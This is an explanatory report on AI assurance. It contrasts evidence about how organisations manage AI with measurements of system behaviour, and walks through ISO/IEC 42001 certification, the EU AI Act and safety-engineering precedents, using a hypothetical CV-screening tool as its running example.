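# Process-based and system-based assurance in AI codes of practice and standards

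## What assurance means and what it can examine

Assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a claim is true. In AI, the claim is about a system or the organisation behind it, for example that a chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons, or that a company checks its training data for errors. Buyers, regulators, insurers and the public rely on such claims, but few of them can inspect the technology themselves. Since 2023, standards bodies and governments have published several documents on how developers should support these claims. They include ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation; the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); the EU's AI Act; and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code).

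The documents draw on two kinds of evidence. Process-based assurance uses evidence of how an organisation develops, manages and monitors AI. System-based assurance uses measurements of how a particular model or system behaves, before or after deployment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jakob Mökander's observation that there is plenty of research on both, but the people who study one rarely talk to the people who study the other.

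### An example: the CV-screening tool

A hypothetical firm sells a CV-screening tool to employers. A recruiter uploads a job description and the applicants' CVs. The tool sends the text to a general-purpose language model that another company trained and rents out over the internet. The tool then returns a score for each applicant and a ranked shortlist, and the recruiter decides whom to interview. The firm wrote the prompts, the software that reads the CVs, a filter that removes names and photographs, and the screen the recruiter sees, but it cannot look inside the model.

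In the EU this tool would count as high-risk. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that analyse and filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a very similar ranking tool, which is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. A tool that only sorts CVs into a searchable database is exempt. The Commission put these examples into draft guidelines and may still update them, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the start of the duties for such systems from August 2026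 to 2 December 2027, the date given in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Claim, evidence and assessor

The definition of assurance used above comes from *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, 2025), a vocabulary standard. (ISO and IEC are the two main international standards organisations; IEEE is a professional body for engineers.) The standard defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a clearly defined property. A claim can include limits on the property's value, the uncertainty of that value, the period the claim covers and the conditions under which it holds. "The tool is fair" does not qualify. "On applications for office jobs in Ireland during 2027, the tool's shortlisting rates for men and women will differ by at most three percentage points" is much closer but still needs a figure for the uncertainty.

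Evidence can be the result of a test, an inspection, a simulation or an audit. It supports a claim only through an argument for why it bears on that claim and under what assumptions. An assessor weighs the evidence and decides whether to rely on the claim. ISO/IEC/IEEE's definition does not mention an assessor, but someone has to hold the confidence, and according to the standard's commentary, people want stronger grounds the more they depend on a system. Assurance is therefore best understood as a relation between a claim, some evidence and an assessor. The same test report can give a great deal of assurance to the firm's engineers, who can rerun the test, and very little to a rejected applicant who has seen only a summary.

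ISO/IEC/IEEE also distinguish whether the system meets its specification from whether the specification meets the real need. Suppose the firm specified that the tool should rank applicants the way experienced recruiters had ranked them. If those recruiters marked down people with foreign degrees, the tool might meet the specification almost perfectly and still be bad.

### The organisation, the development process and the behaviour

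Standards bodies call the thing being assessed the object. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which sets out the field's basic vocabulary, includes products, processes, services, data, designs, persons and organisations among the possible objects. For AI, it helps to distinguish three kinds of object.

An assessor can examine the organisation, which for the CV firm means asking whether it has a policy on AI, who is responsible for what, how complaints reach the people who can act on them, and whether management reviews any of this. The evidence is mostly documents and interviews. The findings apply to many products but give little detail about any of them.

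An assessment of a single product's development process is narrower. The assessor asks where the sample CVs came from, which risks the team listed, who chose the scoring method, what tests the team planned and who approved the release. A firm with excellent general policies can ignore many of them on a product it is rushing to market, so findings about the organisation do not show whether it followed those policies for a particular product.

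The tool's behaviour is how it scores the CVs it is given. Someone with access to it can measure this without knowing anything about the firm.

Process-based assurance covers the organisation and its development process, and system-based assurance covers the system's behaviour. A single document can provide evidence for both. For example, a firm's bias test report might record that the firm tested its shortlisting tool before release, which is evidence about its process, and that the tool shortlisted 38% of the men and 31% of the women, which is evidence about the tool's behaviour. An auditor who confirms only that the test took place has not learned how the tool behaved.

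Kim and colleagues built a method that assesses process through interviews with the people involved, and outcomes through data, models and experimental results. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency. They treated process and outcomes as each an incomplete signal of quality, and did not try to establish that better processes cause better outcomes.

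### Model or system, before release or in use

The label "system-based" is slightly misleading because much of the evidence under it concerns models. An AI system is the product built around a trained model, with its prompts, tools, filters and users. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and architecture, and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system. Similarly, under recital 97 of the AI Act (as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*), models are essential components of systems but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission considers that an AI agent will usually count as a system for the same reason.

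The line between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many of the 43 define a model only by its place in a system. The distinction can decide who is liable. In a Chinese case they describe, the court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It did not blame the underlying model, because it found that components of the app had elicited the model's behaviour.

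The CV tool shows why test results do not carry over between a model and the system built around it. If the firm adds a line to its prompt telling the model to prefer applicants without career gaps, parents who took time off will drop down the rankings, although the model has not changed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term configuration drift for changes like this to a prompt, filter or data source, which can make an earlier assessment out of date. They also point out that the safety of a system cannot be reliably inferred from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still contribute to harm inside a larger system, and a model with worrying abilities may be low-risk behind strong controls.

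The timing of an assessment also affects what it can examine. Before release, the assessor can choose the inputs, repeat the test and compare versions, but has to guess how the system will really be used. Once the system is in use, the assessor can observe real applicants and real recruiters, some of whom will accept the ranking without reading further. But the assessor then controls very little, any harm has already happened, and it is usually impossible to find out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

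The Code's Safety and Security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, puts more weight on assessment before release than on observation in use. It applies to providers of the most advanced models and not to AI systems. Its signatories carry out a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and they commit to lighter evaluations throughout the model's life and to monitoring after release. They also recognise that an assessment should take account of the software into which others will build the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, but nobody at the model's provider is likely to have foreseen this particular firm's prompt. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard that sets out the basic vocabulary also gives less attention to observation in use, since it excludes the assurance of services in ongoing operation.

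### Evaluation, audit and certification

Evaluation is the loosest of the three terms. Brundage and colleagues apply it to any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations operating them. Academics, specialist companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute evaluate models, and developers evaluate their own. An evaluation can report findings without setting a pass mark.

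In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an auditor gathers information about a management system, process, product or service and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Writers on AI use the term "audit" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues reserve it for examining outcomes, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the process, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its governance and computing hardware.

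Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that an object meets the requirements. When a firm makes the same statement about itself, it is called a declaration. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, ISO does not certify anyone itself; outside certification bodies do. Those bodies must meet their own standards on competence and impartiality, which ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards* distinguishes from the standards they certify against. Accreditation is independent confirmation that a certification body is fit to certify.

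Who performs an assessment affects how much an outsider can rely on it. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party when the provider of the object does it, second-party when someone with a user's interest in the object does, such as an employer thinking of buying the CV tool, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A consultant who audits the firm on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. Every certificate or declaration also has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, which a reader needs to know to interpret it.

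### The kinds of document

A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and organisations that use those systems, so the CV firm and the company that trained its model are responsible for different things. The Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight are fairly general, and other documents supply the technical detail.

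A code of practice is a set of commitments that a company chooses to sign. Independent experts drafted the Code, in a process with over 1,400 participants, to give providers of general-purpose models one way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission describes it as voluntary and says it creates no obligations of its own. The chapters on transparency and copyright address all such providers. The chapter on safety and security concerns only the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have the corresponding duties.

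Management-system standards set requirements for an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 does this for AI, and organisations can be certified against it. Certification does not establish compliance with the AI Act, which has its own requirement for a quality management system. The European Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 inconsistent with that requirement and has asked for a separate European standard.

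A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories testing the same tool get comparable results. For CV screening, it might specify how to sample applications, what counts as a wrongful rejection and how to report uncertainty. It does not have to set a pass mark. The Commission's request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covers specifications for accuracy and robustness as well as standards for risk management and quality management. All of these could become harmonised standards, a term that describes a standard's legal role in the EU rather than its contents.

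Voluntary guidance is advice that an organisation can adopt in whole or in part. NIST's framework is the best-known example in AI. Kim and colleagues group it with ISO/IEC 42001 as something organisations use mainly to govern themselves. This fairly describes the purpose of both, although only the ISO/IEC standard leads to a certificate.

### Three claims about one tool

Suppose the CV firm claims in its brochure that the firm is certified, the tool passed its tests, and the model's provider follows the Code. All three claims might be true, but they are about different objects and rest on different evidence, and a buyer cannot infer any one of them from the others.

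Suppose "the firm is certified" means that a certification body audited its management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001. The auditors will have looked for a procedure for testing products and for evidence that staff follow it. Staff can follow a procedure and still miss a fault it was not designed to find, so the firm could be certified even if the tool ranks applicants badly. The certificate also doesn't cover the conduct of the model's provider, which is a separate company.

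The claim "the tool passed its tests" concerns one version of one system, on one set of CVs. Two programmers with no written policies could build a tool that passes, so passing is not evidence that the firm is well run. The brochure does not name the tester. If the firm's own staff ran the tests, the result is first-party evidence. A pass also does not show whether the model's provider signed the Code, because a model from a company that never signed might rank CVs well.

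The claim that the model's provider follows the Code is the furthest from the buyer's concerns. If the model is among the most advanced, the provider has assessed it for systemic risk, which in the AI Act means large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of such models. That assessment is not designed to find a tool that marks down women, though such a tool would be a serious matter for applicants. The transparency chapter is more useful to the firm because it covers the information that providers give to companies building on their models. The firm may still ignore that information, write a careless prompt or test nothing.

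The three claims still bear on one another. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. On that view, the buyer has reason to ask about the provider as well as the firm. A good answer would remove one source of doubt about the tool, but the buyer would still need test results for the tool in the configuration the employer will use.

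## How ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation's management of AI

The CV firm's claim to be certified would normally refer to ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2023) wrote it for organisations of any size or type that provide or use products or services with AI in them, so the CV firm, the company that trained its model and an employer using the tool could each apply for a certificate. The standard shares its clause structure with other management-system standards, such as ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company that already follows one will find much of it familiar.

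### The requirements, step by step

The organisation first determines what its AI systems are for and its role in each, identifies the people and authorities with an interest in them, and decides which of these parties' requirements the management system will address. It then documents the management system's scope, which defines where the rest of the standard applies.

Top management adopts an AI policy, which must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Management also assigns responsibility for conformity with the standard and for reporting on the system's performance.

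The organisation next sets criteria to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks, assesses their potential consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. Repeated assessments should be able to give "consistent, valid and comparable results".

The organisation then chooses controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a filter or a second reviewer, though ISO notes that controls may not always have the intended effect. According to Advisera's *What is ISO 42001?*, Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls in nine sections. The organisation checks its chosen controls against this list to make sure it hasn't missed any necessary ones. It can leave out Annex A controls that it found unnecessary in its risk assessment, and it can add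 its own. It records its choices, and its reasons for including or excluding controls, in a statement of applicability. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

The organisation also needs a process for assessing each AI system's impact on individuals, groups and societies, including the impact of foreseeable misuse. For the CV tool, foreseeable misuse would include a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their CVs. The organisation can use the findings in its risk assessment.

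Once the management system is running, the organisation checks it through internal audits and management reviews. According to ISMS.online's *AI audit checklist*, internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether it works in practice. Top management also reviews the system, using inputs that include the status of earlier actions, changes in circumstances and information on the system's performance, as listed in myctrl.tools' *9 — Performance Evaluation*. If the organisation has not fulfilled a requirement (a nonconformity), it has to analyse the nonconformity and take corrective action, as Splunk's *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?* explains. ISO defines corrective action as eliminating the cause and preventing a recurrence, so repairing the individual fault is not enough.

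### What the organisation decides for itself

The standard sets no maximum error rate, fairness threshold or compulsory benchmark. It does not mandate specific AI controls either, as Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page acknowledges.

The choice of scope probably matters most to anyone reading a certificate. According to the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the "organisation" can be a single department of a larger one. The CV firm could therefore include the team behind its interview-scheduling product and exclude the screening team. The certificate would be genuine but would not help an employer who is buying the screening tool.

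The organisation also sets its own risk criteria. ISO does not fix a level of acceptable risk, but it refers organisations to other documents for help in choosing one, including ISO/IEC 23894, its guidance on managing AI risk. The organisation also sets its own performance targets, called AI objectives, in line with its own policy. Some of the definitions also depend on the organisation's requirements and plans. Data have quality if they meet the organisation's data requirements, and effectiveness is the extent to which it carries out its plans and achieves the results it planned.

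This flexibility is hard to avoid in a standard that has to suit a hospital, a bank and a two-person start-up, and it has limits. The CV firm must include applicants in its risk assessment, because the assessment has to cover consequences for individuals, and its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But the standard contains no figure that an auditor could cite if they thought a target was too lax.

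### The certification audit

The firm hires a certification body, which an accreditation body oversees. Intercom, a software company, received its certificate from Schellman, an audit firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, according to Intercom's *Building trust through responsible AI*. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* explains that every year the accreditor watches the certifier conduct an audit and reviews its methods and the competence of its teams.

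The general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, divide the first audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents, such as the scope, the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. They also check that internal audits and management reviews are under way, and decide whether the firm is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they visit the firm, though they sometimes do part of the work remotely. They interview staff, watch them work and compare records with procedures. For example, if a procedure requires a bias test before every release, the auditors pick some releases and ask for the test reports.

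Auditors cannot read every record, so they sample. Suppose the CV firm changed its prompt 200 times in a year and skipped the required sign-off ten times. An auditor who draws ten of the 200 records at random has about a 59% chance of drawing none of the faulty ones. Experienced auditors look where they expect trouble, which makes them more likely to find faults, but an audit can still miss a fair number of lapses.

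A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan to correct a minor one. The certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit at the end, as Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* page explains. A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole management system.

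A provider may replace a model several times between two audits. At the next audit, the auditors check how the firm handled the changes. According to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard fully covers whether performance stays consistent when a firm retrains a model or changes the underlying technology, so the auditors have little to measure the results against. The consortium also thinks a new firm may be able to obtain a certificate before it is fully operational, if it can show that the procedures and governance are in place. The auditors would then have few or no records of the product in use.

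### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) adds requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. These bodies may not advise their certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name. During an audit, they can point out an opportunity for improvement but cannot recommend a specific solution. Accreditors can check certifiers against these rules clause by clause, as in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body.

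An auditor needs education or training equivalent to a university degree, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training. A team leader normally needs experience of three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Few people had that in 2025, and for up to two years after 2025 ISO accepts three information-security audits instead. One year of AI experience is not much for judging whether a bias test is well designed. The team as a whole must meet higher requirements, including the ability to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

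The team must also know ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessments. These documents affect an audit mainly by shaping what the auditor asks. An auditor who knows them is more likely to notice that the CV firm's impact assessment never mentions disabled applicants. Because both are guidance, departing from them is not a nonconformity in itself. To record one, the auditor has to connect the gap to a requirement of ISO/IEC 42001, or to a procedure in which the firm committed to following the guidance.

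Before the audit, the certifier asks the client what it intends to withhold as confidential. ISO's examples include source code and raw data. If the certifier decides it cannot audit the management system adequately without that material, the audit does not go ahead until the client arranges access. An auditor may therefore certify a company's management of AI without having seen its code or training data.

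### What a certificate asserts

Google lists Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as certified against ISO/IEC 42001, and Google Cloud refers readers to a public database, IAF CertSearch, for the Cloud and Gemini certificate. Google also publishes its certificate for ISO 9001, which covers quality management rather than AI management. The certifier issued that certificate under the same general rules, and in it is unusually frank about what such a document is worth.

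In the spring 2026 issue of the certificate, the certifier EY CertifyPoint (2026) states that the quality management system "as defined and implemented by" Google LLC in Mountain View, California, complies with the standard. Google has held the certification since 11 June 2021. The certifier cites the inherent limitations of sample-based assessments and declines to express "any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation. The certificate does not exempt Google from legal obligations or authorise it to label products or services. The labelling restriction is new, as EY CertifyPoint (2025) included the other disclaimers without it. The certificate therefore supports claims about how Google manages quality but not about how any model behaves.

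ISO requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to carry a similar restriction, stating that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability that the certification is based on. Because it gives only the version, a careful buyer would ask for the statement itself. A product certifier can reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating work, but product certification is a separate procedure.

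Companies do not always describe their certificates so carefully. In an update for Workspace customers, Google (2024) wrote that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". This claim about a product goes further than the certification of a management system can support. Twelve days later, Jeanette Manfra, Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, more accurately announced a certification "for our AI management system" (Manfra, 2024).

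### Adoption

Several large AI companies hold certificates. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced certification of its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services in November 2024. A year later it reported that its first surveillance audit had produced no findings. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and makes the certificate available through its Trust Center. A buyer who wants to know the certificate's scope would need to look there, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certification but doesn't give its scope. Anthropic lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, in an article that refers consumer users elsewhere.

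OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, shows ISO certifications for information security and privacy but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may still hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that it does not list there.

Worldwide numbers of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are harder to find. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the 16 standards it covers. Most of the public evidence is companies announcing their own certification, which doesn't show how many applied and failed.

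The standards body CEN approved ISO's text without modification as a European standard in March 2026. A separate standard, EN 18286, covers the AI Act's quality-management duty and became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

### The CV firm's audit

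Suppose the CV firm puts its screening tool inside the scope and applies for certification. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* the standard lists the documents that an organisation typically keeps, and ISACA, an association for IT auditors, gives examples of more detailed records, such as test results and corrective-action logs. For the CV firm, they might look like this:

| Record | Contents |
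|---|---|
| Scope | Development, sale and support of the screening tool |
| AI policy | Commitments to fair treatment, applicable law and continual improvement |
| Risk assessment | Wrongful rejection of suitable applicants, rated "medium" because recruiters can override the ranking |
| Statement of applicability and treatment plan | Controls chosen, reasons for omitting others, a director's signature accepting the remaining risk |
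| Impact assessment | Effects on applicants, including people with foreign degrees or career gaps |
| Competence records | Training and experience of the developers and testers |
| Test reports and monitoring logs | 27% of suitable applicants wrongly rejected, against a target of at most 30% |
| Internal audit report | Tests done before every release, one report filed late |
| Management review minutes | Decision to keep the 30% target for another year |
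| Corrective-action log | One month at 33%, traced to a changed prompt and fixed |

The 27% comes from a test on 1,000 past applicants whom experienced recruiters had considered suitable. The tool left 270 of them off the shortlist. If 10,000 suitable people apply through the tool in a year and the rate holds, it will wrongly reject about 2,700 of them.

An auditor could review all of these records and find nothing wrong. The firm identified the risk, measured it, compared it with its own criteria and had a manager accept it. When the rate rose above the target, staff found the cause and dealt with it. The auditor would have grounds for a nonconformity if the firm had skipped the tests, ignored the rise or left applicants out of its assessment. ISACA warns that policies without operating reviews and metrics often fail audits, so the firm would probably have needed more than written policies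 to pass. The auditor might also ask how a 30% target fits with a policy of fair treatment, and whether the firm has considered discrimination law. If the firm has a documented answer, the auditor cannot demand a 10% target instead.

A competitor might set a target of 5%, measure 8% and do nothing about it. An auditor could raise a nonconformity for that inaction, although the competitor's tool wrongly rejects far fewer people. An employer who chose between the two firms by certificate could end up with the worse tool.

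## Whether a good process shows that a system is safe

An employer who chooses a CV-screening tool because its maker is certified is inferring how the tool behaves from how the firm works. The inference is common and often reasonable. Passengers board aircraft without knowing anything about the software on board, partly because they trust the way manufacturers develop it. But it depends on four premises:

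1. The practices that the standard prescribes reduce failures.
2. The organisation really follows them.
3. They suit this particular system.
4. The failures that remain are tolerable.

If any of these is false, a tool with a genuine certificate may still be bad. Even if all four are true, the conclusion is only probable. Most of the careful work on this inference comes from engineers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, who have argued about it for more than two decades.

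### Whether the practices reduce failures

Safety engineers turned to process evidence because testing could not demonstrate the low failure rates they needed. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that testing before release can generally demonstrate a rate of about one failure per 1,000 to 10,000 hours. For aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic, the target is one failure per billion flying hours. They cite an estimate that confirming such a rate by testing would take 114,155 years.

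Standards such as DO-178B, for airborne software, and IEC 61508, for safety-related electronics in general, prescribe how to develop the software, with stricter demands for more dangerous functions. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 4, the strictest, a function in continuous use should fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. A developer who follows the prescribed process can claim conformity with the standard without having measured the software's failure rate. DO-178B warns readers not to infer a failure rate from the level to which a team developed the software.

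John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, objected to this approach. In the slides for a talk, *Scientific Certification* (Rushby, 2007), he wrote that there is "No causal or evidential link from processes to goals". He was criticizing standards that list the evidence to produce without explaining why it shows that the software is safe. One of his examples is a demanding measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code. It is unclear whether a good score is meant as evidence of good testing or of good requirements. Rushby did not claim to have shown that careful development has no effect.

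Habli and colleagues call the same problem an inductive gap. Good tools and methods do not necessarily produce software with the required failure rate, and the standards do not explain why they should. They quote Redmill's earlier observation that the practices assigned to each SIL came from value judgements. They also quote McDermid, who thought the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter processes produce software that fails less often, though he acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive. In *The Role of Certification in the Safety Demonstration of COTS EDDs*, which is about devices for nuclear plants, the safety consultants Sofia Guerra and Luke Hinde also find that nobody has demonstrated this link for software.

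One reply is that engineers can estimate how many faults a given process leaves behind, and Guerra and Hinde describe a way to do this. Each stage of development introduces faults at some rate per 1,000 lines of code, and each review or test then catches a proportion of those that remain. Suppose programmers introduce 20 faults per 1,000 lines, and three successive checks catch 50%, 60% and 75% of the faults that reach them. The number left is 20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or one fault per 1,000 lines, so a program of 10,000 lines would contain about ten faults.

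The number of faults gives a cautious estimate of reliability. Under fairly standard assumptions, the mean time between failures is at least *eT/N*, where *N* is the number of faults, *T* is how long the software has been in operation and *e* is about 2.72. With ten faults and 1,000 hours of operation, the minimum is about 272 hours.

This argument does infer behaviour from process, and anyone who doubts it can challenge the individual figures. However, it needs data on how many faults teams introduce and how many each check catches, and Guerra and Hinde know of no such evidence for the steps that the standards prescribe. The argument would also be hard to apply to the CV tool, whose behaviour comes mostly from a trained model. No programmer wrote that model line by line, so it has no obvious equivalent of faults per 1,000 lines.

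### Whether the organisation follows them

The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows that a manufacturer with an approved quality system can ignore it for a long time without being caught. PIP sold silicone breast implants around the world. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen recount in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that around 2000 its managers decided to save money by filling some implants with industrial silicone gel instead of the medical gel that safety standards required. The company used the cheaper gel at random, kept the purchases out of its business records and falsified invoices so that it appeared to be buying the expected amount of medical gel.

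French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. Because PIP had used the gel at random, a woman could find out which kind she had only by having the implants removed. Preliminary studies suggested that PIP implants ruptured and leaked significantly more often than others, and many women had them removed or replaced. PIP went bankrupt, and its managers received long prison sentences.

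EU law required an outside check, so PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body (an independent organisation designated under EU law to assess whether products meet legal requirements). Under the procedure PIP used, the notified body audited the quality system, examined the product's design file and visited periodically to confirm that the manufacturer was applying the approved system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined.

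Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to check. The Court answered in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. They did have a duty to be alert, and once a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensating them to national law.

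A certifier could therefore go ten years without inspecting an implant and still meet its legal duties, as long as nothing made it suspicious. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. That is uncertain, because PIP had falsified invoices, and a German appeal court thought nobody could have expected TÜV Rheinland to discover the fraud with the powers it had.

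Someone who tested the gel would have been harder to deceive. If a quarter of the implants had contained industrial gel (an invented figure), a certifier who tested ten picked at random from hospital stocks would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one that did.

A defender of process evidence can fairly reply that PIP was a fraud, and that no quality system is designed to work when managers are determined to cheat. PIP never gave the practices a chance to work. But this defence doesn't help someone who has to rely on a certificate, because PIP's approval looked the same as an honest manufacturer's. The CV firm's auditor has a similar problem with the firm's bias reports. If the firm invented the results, the auditor would probably need to rerun a test on the live tool to find out.

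The EU's present rules for medical devices provide for periodic on-site audits of manufacturers and the sampling of devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making surveillance audits less frequent and allowing unannounced ones only "for-cause", according to *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (Morgan Lewis, 2025). Morgan Lewis, also a law firm, expects companies to welcome the changes.

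The notified bodies oppose the proposal and have written an open letter against it. Their trade association, TÜV-Verband, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that in many cases safety defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or people were harmed. Its members earn money from audits, but the PIP fraud supports the warning. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, the French authority received information about possible problems in 2009, some nine years after the fraud began. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband complained that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

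### Whether they suit the system

Rushby accepts that prescriptive standards work well in fields that are stable or change slowly. His example is the airborne-software standard, whose successive versions let the industry turn experience and good practice into requirements. The best argument for relying on process is probably this kind of track record. If many teams have built similar products the same way for decades, and the products have rarely failed, the record is evidence for the process even if nobody can explain exactly why it works.

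Rushby does not give the written requirements all the credit. He describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines because of a fuel problem while flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 and had to land in Amsterdam. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send its output to the rest of the aircraft. Both had faults, and the one the system selected as healthier could not send anything. The backups did not take over because the computers had not reported that both had failed.

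Rushby suggests that current practices may be insufficient without a safety culture, by which he means knowledge and habits that no standard spells out. If he is right, a new company could follow every written requirement and get worse results than the companies whose experience shaped the standard.

He considers prescriptive standards less suitable for novel problems and methods, and both are common in AI. ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in 2023, and companies replace their models so often that there is no long record of similar products.

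Even in older fields, a prescribed process may not suit a particular product. Guerra and Hinde point out that the verification techniques in IEC 61508 do not depend on how complex the software is. In the earlier example, a program of 100,000 lines developed in the same way would contain about 100 faults instead of ten, and its minimum time between failures would fall from 272 hours to 27. Certifiers also make assumptions about how people will use a device. A device that shuts down when it detects a fault may be safe in most places but dangerous in a plant that needs it to keep running. Guerra and Hinde's firm has found significant weaknesses in the development of devices that already had SIL 3 certificates, though they don't report how many.

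In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began a pilot of "precertification" for makers of medical software, to find out how far it could rely on assessments of companies. The trade article *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (RAPS) describes the idea as clearing products based on how much regulators trusted the manufacturer. The FDA would assess a company's culture and methods, review its individual products more lightly and monitor how they performed in use.

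The agency's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (FDA, 2022), describes two kinds of test. In the first, FDA staff took products the agency had already reviewed and tried replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the company appraisal. Short summaries that said more than that the company was precertified raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. In the second, staff compared ordinary reviews of new products with mock applications that contained an appraisal and a shorter product review. The mock applications did not affect the real decisions.

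Only nine companies took part in the pilot, because collecting the same information from ten or more would have required approval under a US law on government paperwork. The FDA also limited the formal trial to one route to market, so few products were available to test. It had not set its appraisal criteria in advance, and the resulting appraisals were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The agency collected 250 indicators and metrics from the companies and other sources, on matters such as complaints, defects and security.

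The FDA concluded that information about how a company develops software could be used for several of its products, which might reduce the need for individual reviews. But appraisals could not replace reviews of each product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and these reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. The agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It also concluded that it needed new legal powers to run the programme as planned.

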